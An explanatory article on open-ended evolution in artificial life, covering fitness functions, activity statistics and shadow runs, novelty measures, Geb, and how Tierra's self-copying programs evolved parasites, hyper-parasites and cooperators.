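# Open-ended evolution with and without fitness functions, from artificial life to multi-agent learning

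## What is open-ended evolution, and what is disputed about it?

Open-ended evolution is the continuing production of new forms by an evolving system that never settles into a final state. The standard example is life on Earth, which has evolved for about four billion years. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of roughly a trillion species of microbes alone and notes that most scientists consider biological evolution open-ended and still at work. The phrase is used mainly in artificial life, a field that studies living things by building lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. These systems have not clearly matched nature. Tierra and Avida, two of the best known, are populations of small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, both produced a rich diversity of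 organisms at first and then petered out.

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between "end" as a stopping point and "end" as a purpose. A roll of the dice has no purpose but soon stops. A system that cycles forever through the same few states never stops, yet in a sense it has already reached its end. Biological evolution has neither a stopping point nor a specific objective, and Banzhaf and colleagues think this is probably what "open-ended" should mean. Researchers also dispute exactly how to define and measure open-ended evolution.

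### Variation, inheritance and selection

Darwin's explanation of evolution rests on three conditions. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some individuals leave more offspring than others because of those differences (selection). When all three hold, traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations.

Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, pointed out that the theory of evolution is supposed to explain both why there are so many kinds of organism and why organisms fit their surroundings so well. Selection may improve a population's fit without producing anything that anyone would call a new kind of organism, and much of the argument over open-endedness comes from this difference between fit and diversity.

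For artificial systems a slightly different breakdown is more useful. The artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, describes every evolutionary system as a combination of generation, evaluation and reproduction. Generation turns a genotype (the inherited description) into a phenotype (the body or behaviour that results). Evaluation settles which phenotypes get to reproduce. Reproduction then copies the successful ones with some variation. In simplified notation, his evaluation step is

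(lifetime, timing and number of offspring, mates) = *E*(*p*, *a*, *b*)

where *p* is the phenotype, *a* is the non-living environment and *b* is the other organisms nearby. The fixed laws of the world also shape *E*: the laws of aerodynamics, for instance, help determine whether a bird with a given wing can fly. The formula is very general, and it leaves open who or what implements *E*, and whether *E* can change while the system runs.

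### Fitness functions and realised fitness

In a genetic algorithm, an optimisation method modelled on evolution, the designer implements *E* directly by writing a fitness function, a score used to choose which individuals reproduce. Suppose each individual is a string of 20 bits and the fitness function counts the ones. The algorithm starts with a hundred random strings, which average about ten ones each. It scores them and picks parents, favouring those with high scores. It then copies the parents, occasionally flipping a bit and often splicing two parents together, replaces the old population with the copies, and repeats the process.

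A string with 12 ones has 8 zeros, so 8 of its 20 single flips raise the score. At 19 ones only one flip raises it, and at 20 none does. The population improves until most strings are all ones or nearly so, and then it stays that way. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, describes this as the usual course of such systems, in which individuals move towards a predefined, usually static peak and generally remain on it.

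Suppose a computer's memory holds programs that only copy themselves, each copying one of its own instructions per time step. When the memory is full, each new copy overwrites the oldest program. One program is 60 instructions long, and a mutant is only 30. Over 300 steps, while there is still room, the longer program doubles five times to 32 copies, and the shorter one doubles ten times to 1,024. Once the memory fills, the short programs supply most of the new copies and the long ones disappear, even though nobody wrote any code to favour short programs.

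Both worlds have realised fitness, the number of descendants an individual actually leaves, but only the bit strings have a fitness function. A string's score can still differ from its realised fitness, since a high-scoring string may leave no offspring if it isn't randomly drawn as a parent. Selection among the bit strings is extrinsic because the rule acts from outside the simulated world, whereas selection among the self-copying programs is intrinsic because it results from the individuals' own interactions and from limited resources. Researchers also call the fitness in such intrinsic systems implicit. For example, *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) studies a model in which agents' survival depends only implicitly on how well they find a periodically replenished resource.

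Under intrinsic selection, the designer still influences what evolves, by choosing conditions instead of a score. For example, if the designer of the copying programs gave each one processor time in proportion to its length, the 60-instruction program would reproduce as fast as the 30-instruction one, and the pressure towards shortness would disappear.

Many systems lie somewhere between these two examples. In work by Daniel Hillis that Taylor describes, a population of sorting algorithms evolved alongside a population of lists. Algorithms reproduced by sorting the lists correctly, and lists reproduced by being hard for the algorithms to sort. As each population improved, the other faced a harder test, and the resulting algorithms were better than those that evolved against a fixed set of tests. But the task was still sorting, and neither population could have evolved a different one. Arend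 Hintze later built a still simpler system, in which agents trace paths across a grid and score more for squares that few others have crossed. Taylor (2020) observes in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* that the function there is hard-coded, but the score a given path earns changes with what the rest of the population is doing. An extrinsic fitness function therefore does not have to set a fixed target.

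### Where the term came from

Researchers were running evolutionary experiments on computers in the 1950s, well before the phrase "open-ended evolution" was in common use. Bedau (1998), in *Four Puzzles about Life*, cites the phrase from two 1992 papers, one by Kristian Lindgren and one by Thomas Ray, the biologist who built Tierra. He also cites John Holland's "perpetual novelty", from the same year, for the same idea. These early uses do not establish who coined the term, and the idea is older. In 1969, the biologist Conrad Waddington argued that mutations which merely insert new parameters into existing programmes are not enough, and that some must "rewrite the programmes".

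Ray made the idea prominent by including it in his conception of life. He would count a system as living if it was "self-replicating, and capable of open-ended evolution". This made open-endedness something like a requirement for a field that hoped to create life and not only imitate it. Tierra then failed to keep innovating, and Taylor credits this failure, in Tierra and in other computational systems, with starting open-ended evolution as a field of research. In 2000, *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, by Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, listed fourteen grand challenges for the field, one of which was to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life.

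Biologists have used the phrase much less. *Open-Ended Evolution*, by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, reports that Guillaume Beslon made this point at a 2015 workshop in York. He said that mathematical models in evolutionary biology have historically concentrated on stable states, although novelty appears throughout the biological literature under other names. The same report calls understanding open-ended evolution a "holy grail" of artificial life and concedes that there is little agreement on definitions. In 2024, *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, by Soros, Adams and colleagues, still judged the challenge nowhere near fully solved.

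### Three questions inside the dispute

Researchers who disagree about open-ended evolution are often answering different questions, such as whether a designer must supply an objective, whether selection is needed at all, and whether a fixed set of rules can produce new kinds of things.

In the bit-string example, the objective looks like a hindrance because evolution stops once the population has met it. Taylor argues more generally that individuals will climb to a local optimum and stay there if they do not interact and the rules of evaluation and reproduction never change. Letting the mutation process itself evolve can free them from that optimum, but they will still stop at the best score the fixed evaluation allows, so continued exploration requires what counts as fit to keep changing.

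The organisms can supply that change themselves. Bedau, who credits the idea to Norman Packard, describes a loop in which one organism evolves a new behaviour that alters its neighbours' environment, and the neighbours' adaptations then alter the first organism's environment. Among the self-copying programs, a mutant might drop its own copying instructions and run a neighbour's instead. This makes it shorter still, but it can copy itself only while neighbours with copying instructions remain. Parasites of roughly this kind appeared in Tierra.

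Others doubt that any of this is required. At the York workshop, Nathaniel Virgo argued that open-endedness is a property of fitness landscapes (the map from possible organisms to their fitness) rather than of the evolutionary process, so coevolution and changing environments might be unnecessary. Alastair Channon, also at the workshop, complicated both positions with an example in which the bit strings vary in length and the fitness function favours longer ones. New adaptations then keep appearing forever under a designer's objective, but nobody would find them interesting. The original bit-string example therefore shows only that evolution stops when its objective has a reachable maximum.

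Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry model has a fitness function that is fixed in advance but can score clusters of entities as well as single ones, so the range of things selection can act on jumps when clusters form. Packard and colleagues regard the extrinsic function as a possible shortcoming, but they count the model as significant progress towards the emergence of hierarchy. This makes it hard to argue that a fitness function by itself rules out open-endedness.

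A separate question is whether selection is needed at all. Bedau holds that natural selection is neither sufficient nor necessary for the continual production of significant adaptive novelty. It is insufficient because its dynamics often stabilise, after which mutations yield only trivial variants of familiar adaptations. It is unnecessary, he argues, because other adaptive mechanisms could also produce such novelty, such as Lamarckian selection (in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired) and Hebbian learning (in which connections between neurons strengthen with joint activity). A Darwinian can reply that these mechanisms also keep some variants at the expense of others, so Bedau has only widened the notion of selection. This reply is weaker for human technology, which Bedau and colleagues have studied through patent records. Inventors aim at goals and combine ideas from many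 sources, so the variation is not blind, though the market certainly selects among inventions afterwards.

The hardest of the three questions concerns new kinds of innovation. Taylor complained that most systems with intrinsic selection produce "more-of-the-same" innovations, such as better-optimised code. He contrasted these with the evolution of flight, new senses and many-celled bodies, and reserved the word "creative" for processes that can produce such innovations. By this definition, a system can be open-ended without being creative.

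Taylor's 2018 framework distinguishes three kinds of novelty. Exploratory novelties fit the observer's existing model of the system (a simulated creature with longer legs). Expansive novelties require a change to the model but can still be described with its underlying concepts (legs, where creatures had only slithered). Transformational novelties require a new concept (flight, where everything had lived on the ground). Taylor then identified thirteen ways in which organisms could influence generation, evaluation and reproduction, either their own or one another's. All thirteen help to keep a population moving through its space of possible forms, but none enlarges that space. He concluded that a fairly standard Darwinian analysis directly accounts only for exploratory open-endedness.

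Taylor himself raises the objection that in nature the additional possibilities were always present in the laws of physics and chemistry, so when flight appeared, only the observer's model had to expand. If so, fixed rules can produce new kinds of things as long as the rules are rich enough, and the trouble with artificial worlds is that their rules are not. The theorist Peter Cariani takes the stricter view that a program can recombine its basic elements but never add to them.

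### The Darwinian answer and the creative-emergence answer

These arguments give two broad answers. The Darwinian answer is that variation and selection suffice, that fitness may be entirely implicit, and that artificial systems stall because they are small and simple. Virgo tentatively reached a similar conclusion at York, suggesting that open-endedness on a computer might just require larger search spaces, less trivial fitness functions, larger populations, weaker selection and more computer time. This answer is attractive because it needs no extra ingredient in the theory, but it is difficult to refute because one can always blame a stalled run on the size of the computer.

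According to the creative-emergence answer, novelty needs something that selection among given elements cannot supply. Selection sorts the variants that arise but does not explain why they include a wing. In a similar spirit, *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) traces life's open-ended creativity to self-reference and self-modification, which conventional mathematical and computational formalisms struggle to model without running into paradox. The paper still treats genetic programming and self-modifying algorithms, among other places, as possible sources of better models, so it does not rule out computational approaches. Defenders of this answer need to explain what selection cannot supply and how to tell a truly new element from a combination that no one had noticed before.

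These are loose tendencies, and many researchers hold parts of both. Taylor favours intrinsic selection, as a Darwinian might, but also thinks Darwinian analysis leaves out the most interesting novelties. Bedau denies that natural selection is necessary or sufficient, but the mechanism he describes in most detail is organisms adapting to one another. The York participants concluded that there is more than one interesting kind of open-ended evolution, so someone can accept the Darwinian answer for one kind but not another.

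### Why the questions matter for learning agents

The same questions arise when agents learn together, because which behaviour works for one agent depends on what the others have learned. Taylor lists the hide-and-seek agents of Bowen Baker and colleagues, which act in a simulated physical world, alongside evolved virtual creatures as notable examples of interesting behaviour. Soros and colleagues cite a claim from AI research that open-endedness is essential for any artificial superhuman intelligence.

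These questions matter to anyone who has to predict or control such a population. If the designer's objective determines what the agents become, studying that objective can help forecast their behaviour, and rewriting it can change how they behave. If much of the pressure comes from the agents themselves, the designer, like the person allotting processor time to the copying programs, can set conditions but may find their effects hard to foresee. And if new kinds of behaviour can appear, a safety test that covers only known kinds will miss some of the new ones.

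## How can one tell whether a system is open-ended?

Claiming that Tierra petered out and life on Earth did not requires a way to measure the difference. Counting new forms is not enough, because mutation keeps producing new genotypes in almost any population and most vanish within a few generations. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting only the innovations that last, and much of the later work on testing refines or reacts against their idea.

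### Evolutionary activity and the shadow run

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give the version that other researchers have since tried to pass. The researcher first decides which components of the system to follow, such as genes, whole genotypes or, in the fossil record, families of species. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The reading on the counter is the component's activity, *aᵢ*(*t*) for component *i* at time *t*. A harmful innovation usually disappears quickly, so a high reading suggests that the component does something useful. From the counters of all the components alive at time *t*, one calculates:

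- diversity, *D*(*t*) = the number of components alive
- total activity = the sum of all the *aᵢ*(*t*)
- mean activity = total activity / *D*(*t*)
- new activity = the sum of those *aᵢ*(*t*) that lie between *a*₀ and *a*₁, divided by *D*(*t*)

The window from *a*₀ to *a*₁ picks out components that have lasted long enough to look useful but are still fairly young.

Suppose a short run has four components. W persists throughout, X disappears after step 2, Y appears at step 3 and Z at step 5. The window extends from step 4 to step 5.

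| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of W | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Activity of X | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Activity of Y | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Activity of Z | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Diversity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
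| Mean activity in the shadow | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

At step 6 the three surviving counters are 6, 4 and 2, so their total is 12 and their mean is 4. Only Y is inside the window, so new activity is 4/3, or about 1.33.

The last row is there because a component can also survive by luck. To measure how much activity luck alone produces, Bedau and colleagues run a shadow population alongside the real system. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces, with the same mutation rate, and whenever an organism dies, a random shadow member dies. No shadow genotype can therefore survive because it is well adapted. In the example, no shadow component lasts longer than three steps, so a window that starts at 4 excludes them all. Subtracting the shadow's mean activity at step 6 leaves 2 for the real run. In real data, the readings from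 the two runs overlap, and the window surrounds the level at which a reading is equally likely to come from either.

Bedau and colleagues defined three classes of systems based on the long-term trends in these corrected statistics. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon later split class 3 according to which statistic keeps growing.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
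|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | zero | zero | all shadow runs of Echo |
| 2 | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo under favourable settings |
| 3a | unbounded | positive | bounded | families in the fossil record |
| 3b | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |
| 3c | unbounded | positive | unbounded | – |

A statistic counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero in the long run, which means that it must grow roughly in proportion to time. A quantity that grew forever as the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would reach 10 after 100 steps and 1,000 after a million.

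Echo, in the table, is a model by John Holland whose agents carry strings of letters that determine which agents they fight, trade with and mate with. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, the probability that agents interact, and a tax on the agents' resources. With almost no mutation, only one genotype exists at a time. With mutation at nearly every position, almost every child differs from its parent, so selection has nothing to preserve. Both extremes belong to class 1. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and a substantial tax, Echo reached class 2, but its diversity always levelled off.

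The fossil record did reach class 3, in data sets of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and 3,358 families of marine animals. However, nobody can run a shadow of the biosphere, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that more fossils are available from recent periods, which may exaggerate the rise in diversity. The finding that life has no ceiling is therefore less certain than the finding that Echo has one.

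### Geb and the revised test

In 2006 Channon reported that his system, Geb, was the first artificial one to reach class 3. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid that holds at most 400 agents, each with an evolved neural network. An agent can turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Geb has no fitness function, and all selection comes from these actions. Channon's components were parts of the genetic rules that build the networks, and he counted a rule only if an agent could use it in development.

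The run Channon reports in detail lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. In the last million steps, about 27 per cent of the activity readings in the real run lay above the window for new activity, while under 3.5 per cent of the shadow's readings reached the window's lower edge. New activity stayed positive and mean activity kept climbing. Three of the twenty runs went differently. In two, the population nearly died out, and in the third, a mutation that stopped agents reproducing spread through the only species. Channon attributes all three outcomes to the small population size.

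Geb passed in a different way from the biosphere. Its diversity could not grow much, because Channon had capped the size of the networks and the grid had room for only a couple of species at a time. Total activity rose because many components stayed in use for very long periods while new ones kept establishing themselves. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in a footnote but had never observed it.

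After his system Geb passed, Channon looked for faults in the test. His main worry was that after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow population drifts so far genetically from the real one that it no longer shows what chance alone would do to the real one. He therefore revised the test to reset the shadow at intervals to a copy of the real population, and to correct the activity of each component separately instead of only the averages. Geb passed the revised test too, and Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that it was still the only system to have done so. They knew of one other artificial system that had passed the original test, a computational ecosystem by Pichler, but did not know of anyone having tried the revised test on it.

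Other researchers suspected that the original test was too easy. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (Maley, 1999) describes a series of toy models, the last of which produced unbounded activity. Maley called this result "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than these statistics capture. The revised test has held up better. Channon cites experiments by Stout and Spector, who tried and failed to pass it with deliberately unlifelike systems. They found that innovation seemed to trade off against persistence when the fitness function was simple.

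Still, passing such a test reveals little about what has evolved. Channon could describe Geb's first dominant species, whose members turn in circles while fighting and mating, and the "rebels" that evolved to turn and face them. But many of the rebels' networks were too complicated to understand, and he could say only that later species were different. At the York workshop, he listed evidence of complex evolved behaviours, and of long sequences of them, among the field's critical milestones.

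### What MODES adds

A system can fail to be open-ended in several ways, which a single yes-or-no verdict can hide. At York, Emily Dolson suggested asking what might be holding a system back. She distinguished change in the population, the arrival of entirely new strategies, growth in the complexity of the most complex individual, and growth in meaningful diversity. She and her colleagues later developed MODES, a set of measures of change, novelty, complexity and diversity. A population that cycles forever through the same three strategies scores high on change and zero on novelty. A population that keeps producing new strategies, none more elaborate than the last, shows continued novelty but no growth in complexity.

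MODES also replaces the shadow with a persistence filter, which counts an organism only if it still has living descendants after a set number of generations. This removes the need for a second simulation but requires a complete family tree, which is easy to record in software.

Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, give a reason to keep such measures separate. In their simulation, cells on a grid run small programs and can form groups that resemble many-celled bodies. They evolved 40 populations through 101 three-hour sessions each, then studied one closely because its groups grew in a distinctive asymmetrical shape. To measure complexity, they disabled instructions in the genome one at a time, made each altered strain compete against the original, and counted the instructions whose loss significantly changed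 fitness. This method mirrors the MODES measure. To measure adaptation, they made a typical genome from each session compete against the previous session's population.

They found ten distinct body forms. New forms, complexity and fitness were only loosely linked, and sometimes changed in different directions. A rise in one is therefore not reliable evidence of a rise in the others, although one hand-picked population is not enough to tell how often they diverge.

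### Kinds of novelty

Activity statistics do not distinguish a slightly better version of something old from a new kind of thing. Banzhaf and colleagues draw that distinction by defining novelty relative to a model, which describes the entities in a system and how they relate, and a meta-model, which is the set of concepts available for building the model. They call a change variation if the existing model still fits, as when a finch's beak grows longer. A change is innovation if it needs a new entry in the model but no new concept, as when a new species appears in an ecosystem. It is emergence if it needs a new concept, as when single cells first form a many-celled body.

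Taylor's exploratory, expansive and transformational novelties correspond to the variation, innovation and emergence of Banzhaf and colleagues, on whose scheme he based his own. The same system can still be open-ended under one scheme and not the other. Taylor counts continuing variation as open-ended, and Banzhaf and colleagues do not. He does so because a fixed space of possibilities may be too large to exhaust. For example, there are more strings of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. The schemes also differ on repeated events. Banzhaf and colleagues update the meta-model after each new concept, so if multicellular bodies evolved five times, only the first would be emergence. Taylor judges every event by the model in use at the start, so all five would be transformational. He does this because each such event opens up further possibilities, whether or not something similar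 has happened before.

Banzhaf and colleagues suggest combining their categories with the existing statistics. A researcher could then measure variation, innovation and emergence separately and find, for instance, that innovation continues after emergence has stopped.

### Novelty for an observer

Researchers in machine learning have proposed a definition that needs no list of components. Hughes and colleagues put it forward in 2024, and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate it formally. It concerns a system that produces a sequence of outputs and an observer who tries to predict them. In simplified notation, let *L*(*t*, *s*) be the expected error when an observer who has seen everything up to time *t*, and learns nothing afterwards, predicts the output at a later time *s*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

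- Novelty: for every *t* < *s* there is some later *u* > *s* with *L*(*t*, *u*) > *L*(*t*, *s*).
- Learnability: for every *t* < *s* < *u*, *L*(*s*, *u*) < *L*(*t*, *u*).

An observer who has seen the system's outputs only up to time *t* will find that any later output is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict, but seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions.

For an observer who knows that a coin is fair, its flips meet neither the novelty condition nor the learnability condition. The expected error is the same on every flip, however far ahead, and past flips do not help predict future ones. An observer who does not yet know whether the coin is fair can learn that from the flips, but once their model is frozen, all later flips are equally hard to predict, so novelty still fails. Random noise can meet the novelty condition if the outputs keep getting longer.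 If a system prints one random digit, then two, then three, and so on, each output is harder to predict in full than the last, and only the learnability condition rules the system out.

A repeating pattern such as ABCABC fails for a different reason. Once an observer recognises the pattern, they can predict every later letter perfectly, so later letters never become harder to predict and more history cannot reduce the error.

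Suppose a system publishes one proof at a time. Each proof introduces a lemma (a smaller result that other proofs can use) and relies on all the lemmas before it. If the observer's error equals the number of unfamiliar lemmas a proof relies on, then *L*(*t*, *s*) = *s* − 1 − *t*. An observer who stops reading after proof 10 finds one unfamiliar lemma in proof 12 and nine in proof 20. An observer who reads through proof 15 finds only four in proof 20. Both conditions hold as long as the proofs continue.

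Real mathematics may fail the learnability condition, which requires every addition to the history to help predict every later output. A new proof in geometry may not help anyone predict the next one in number theory, and a single unhelpful proof breaks the condition. A practical test would have to check whether history helps on average. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Someone who cannot follow the proofs learns nothing from them, and an ideal reasoner who could derive every consequence of the axioms at once might find nothing new. Sheth and colleagues accept this subjectivity because they want to assess risks relative to an observer, and the novelty condition is directly relevant to how far ahead anyone can forecast such a system.

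### Deciding in advance what to count

All these tests require researchers to choose what to count before the run starts. Bedau and colleagues admit that their statistics apply only once someone has decided what the components are, so the statistics would not directly detect a new kind of component. David Ackley pressed this objection at York. A researcher who counts cells may keep counting them after they have joined into bodies, and so miss the major transition, when formerly independent replicators begin to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

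Bedau and colleagues reply that an important innovation at one level usually shows up at others. For example, a count of cell types would jump when multicellular life appeared, even if nobody was counting bodies. They saw no such jump in Echo and inferred that higher levels were probably not forming there. This method would miss a new level that did not affect the existing count. Ackley proposed identifying the components from the data by searching a simulated space for patterns that repeat almost exactly, following them through time, and then repeating the search at larger scales.

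The observer-based definition avoids a list of components, but it defines novelty relative to a model, so someone still has to choose that model (the observer), the measure of error and the format of the outputs. Perhaps the best a researcher can do is to state these choices before the run and check whether reasonable changes to them would change the verdict.

### What a finite run can show

A finite run can neither confirm nor refute the novelty condition in the observer-based definition. A harder-to-predict output may still appear even if none has so far, and any that has appeared may be the last. Learnability is easier to refute, since it fails if there is any point at which more history does not improve prediction.

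Banzhaf and colleagues also raise a physical objection. If each entity is made of ten entities from the level below, one entity at level 6 contains a million basic parts and one at level 9 contains a billion, so a finite world must run out of material for new levels. They therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness, which may exist only in mathematics, from effective open-endedness, which requires only enough new things.

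The York participants discussed two kinds of evidence for effective open-endedness, one of which comes from fitting curves. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, a power law with no upper limit best describes the rise in fitness. That rise keeps slowing, however, so a statistic that followed the same curve would count as bounded under Bedau and colleagues' definition.

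The other kind of evidence is Ackley's indefinite scalability. Suppose diversity levels off at 50 species in a small world, at 80 when the researcher doubles the space, and at 120 after another doubling. Each run has a ceiling, but so far the ceiling depends on the available resources rather than the rules. Preliminary results that Channon presented in 2008 suggested that the diversity of components in Geb might scale this way. Taylor and colleagues concede that a finite number of doublings, like a finite run, cannot prove unbounded growth. They recommend claims with a stated range, such as growth without a ceiling up to a certain time or world size.

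### Complexity without selection

Subtracting a shadow removes everything that random selection would also have produced, some of which may matter. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. By complexity they mean roughly how much an organism's parts differ from one another. Suppose an animal has two identical segments, and the length of each randomly increases or decreases by one unit each generation. After *t* generations the typical difference between them is √(2*t*), or about 14 units after 100 generations. The animal has become more complex in this sense without any selection for the difference.

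Diversity followed a similar pattern in Echo, where the shadows often contained more genotypes than the real runs because selection in the real runs removed poorly adapted ones. Subtracting the shadow, or counting only instructions that affect fitness, as Moreno and colleagues do, excludes this kind of growth.

Bedau and colleagues can fairly reply that they designed the test to measure adaptive innovation, and that drift in segment length is not what anyone hoped to find in an artificial world. But later adaptations can build on unselected differences, as when a segment that has drifted in shape turns out to be useful as a paddle. The activity statistics would count the paddle once it had lasted, but not the drift that made it possible. To find out how much selection contributes to open-endedness, a researcher would therefore need to report both the real run and the shadow, not only the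 difference between them.

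## How does Tierra produce novelty without a fitness function?

A genetic algorithm needs a fitness function because its individuals are passive data that the simulator has to select and copy. Ray argues in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that self-copying programs do not need one and can find ways to survive that no designer would have thought to reward. He put a single self-copying program into an otherwise empty memory and let it multiply. Its descendants included parasites, hosts that resisted them, and programs that could reproduce only in groups.

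### The simulated machine

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Ray used a simulated machine because he worried that machine code evolving directly on real hardware might turn into a virus that nobody could eradicate, whereas organisms in a simulated machine are only data. In most of his experiments the memory, which he called the "soup", held about 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupies a block of this memory and has its own simulated processor. It can write only to this block and to a second one that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and run any other organism's code, which all the parasites in Tierra depend on.

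In ordinary machine code almost any random change breaks the program, so Ray designed a language that tolerates mutation better. It has only 32 instructions, each five bits long, which makes every five-bit pattern a valid instruction. No instruction contains a number, so a program that needs the number 4 sets a register (a small store inside the processor) to zero, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and shifts it left twice.

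Jumps in Tierra also differ from those in most machine languages, which specify the exact address to jump to. Each jump instruction is followed by a template, a short pattern of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1. The system searches outward for the nearest complementary pattern and continues running the program from there, so a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to one another by complementary shape rather than by location. The search usually extends 200 to 400 instructions and does not stop at the organism's boundary.

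A "slicer" gives each organism in a circular queue a turn of processor time. Ray could make all turns equal or dependent on the organism's length. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a "reaper" begins to kill organisms from the top of a second queue. New organisms enter this queue at the bottom, so the risk of death generally rises with age. Organisms move up the queue when their instructions cause errors and down when they successfully execute either of two difficult instructions.

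Variation comes from several sources. About one random bit in the soup flips for every 10,000 instructions executed, and copying flips another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also sometimes misfire, for example by adding two instead of one. Once parasites have evolved, their sloppy copying moves pieces of code between organisms, and Ray found that evolution could then continue without any of the built-in mutations.

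Ray's handwritten ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of these only form templates. It locates the templates at its beginning (1111) and end (1110) and subtracts their addresses to find its length. It then requests a block of memory of that size and calls its copying routine, marked by 1100, which copies one instruction per pass. Finally, it executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor.

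### Why fast copiers spread

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. Its copying loop takes ten instructions to copy one, so copying accounts for roughly 800 of the 813. The shortest self-copying program that Ray reports is 22 instructions long, has a six-instruction loop, and makes its first copy in 146 instructions. If every program gets equal turns, the short program's population can double five times while the ancestor executes 5 × 146 = 730 instructions, too few to finish its first copy.

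More generally, suppose that a program of length *ℓ* executes *kℓ* instructions to copy itself, and that its turn is proportional to *ℓ*^*p*, where Ray chooses *p*. Its rate of copying is then proportional to

*ℓ*^*p* / (*kℓ*) = *ℓ*^(*p*−1) / *k*

Turns are equal when *p* = 0 and proportional to length when *p* = 1. At *p* = 1, only *k*, the time needed to copy one instruction, still affects how fast a program reproduces. Based on measured times for copies after the first, the 22-instruction program reproduces 5.7 times as fast as the ancestor with equal turns, but only 1.6 times as fast with turns proportional to length. If *p* is above 1, longer programs have the advantage.

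### The arms race

Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit in the ancestor can produce one by changing the template of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which is also the template at the end of the program. The mutant's search for its own end now stops at the copying routine, so it calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring has no copying routine. When it calls for one, the search continues into its neighbours' code, and if an ancestor is close enough, the offspring's processor runs the ancestor's routine and copies the offspring.

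The parasite uses its own processor time, so it doesn't harm the host directly, but the two compete for memory. They also run the same loop, so with equal turns a parasite that always has a host within reach copies itself about 80/45, or 1.8, times as fast as the host. This advantage shrinks as hosts become rare. If hosts lie at random in a soup of 60,000 instructions and the search extends 300 instructions each way, each search covers a hundredth of the soup, and the chance of finding at least one of *H* hosts is about 1 − e^(−*H*/100).

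| Hosts in the soup | Parasites with a host in reach | Parasite's copying rate (host = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.12 |
| 83 | 56% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.32 |

In this simplified model, the parasite loses its advantage when fewer than about 83 hosts remain. In Tierra itself, failed calls also count as errors, so parasites without hosts move up the reaper's queue and die sooner. The hosts then recover, followed by the parasites. When Ray switched off mutation and let the two multiply together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

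Parasites could also preserve diversity. Ray started a soup with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 of the 20 survived alongside it. He describes only this one comparison, so it is unclear how reliable the effect is.

Programs of 79 instructions often dominated a soup for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to invade. Ray tested this resistance by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two programs of a 79-instruction type. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite later evolved and could coexist with these hosts. Seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one of the original 45. Ray tried 14 other 51-instruction parasites against the same host, and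 all failed.

Some hosts then evolved into hyper-parasites, which use a parasite's processor to reproduce themselves. Ray's example is 80 instructions long and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, control passes to the hyper-parasite's own code instead of returning to the parasite. That code loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) calls this "energy parasitism", because it takes processor time, and calls the borrowing of code "informational parasitism".

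The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left communities of closely related programs. In these communities, a cooperative program of 61 instructions evolved. To return to its first instruction, the program jumps to a template at the end of a similar program just before it in memory, and execution then runs past the end of that neighbour and back into the cooperator. Without such a neighbour, it cannot reproduce. Ray thinks selection favoured this arrangement because it allowed shorter templates, and so a shorter program. Later, cheaters of 27 instructions appeared, which sit between two cooperators and capture the processor as it passes from one to the other.

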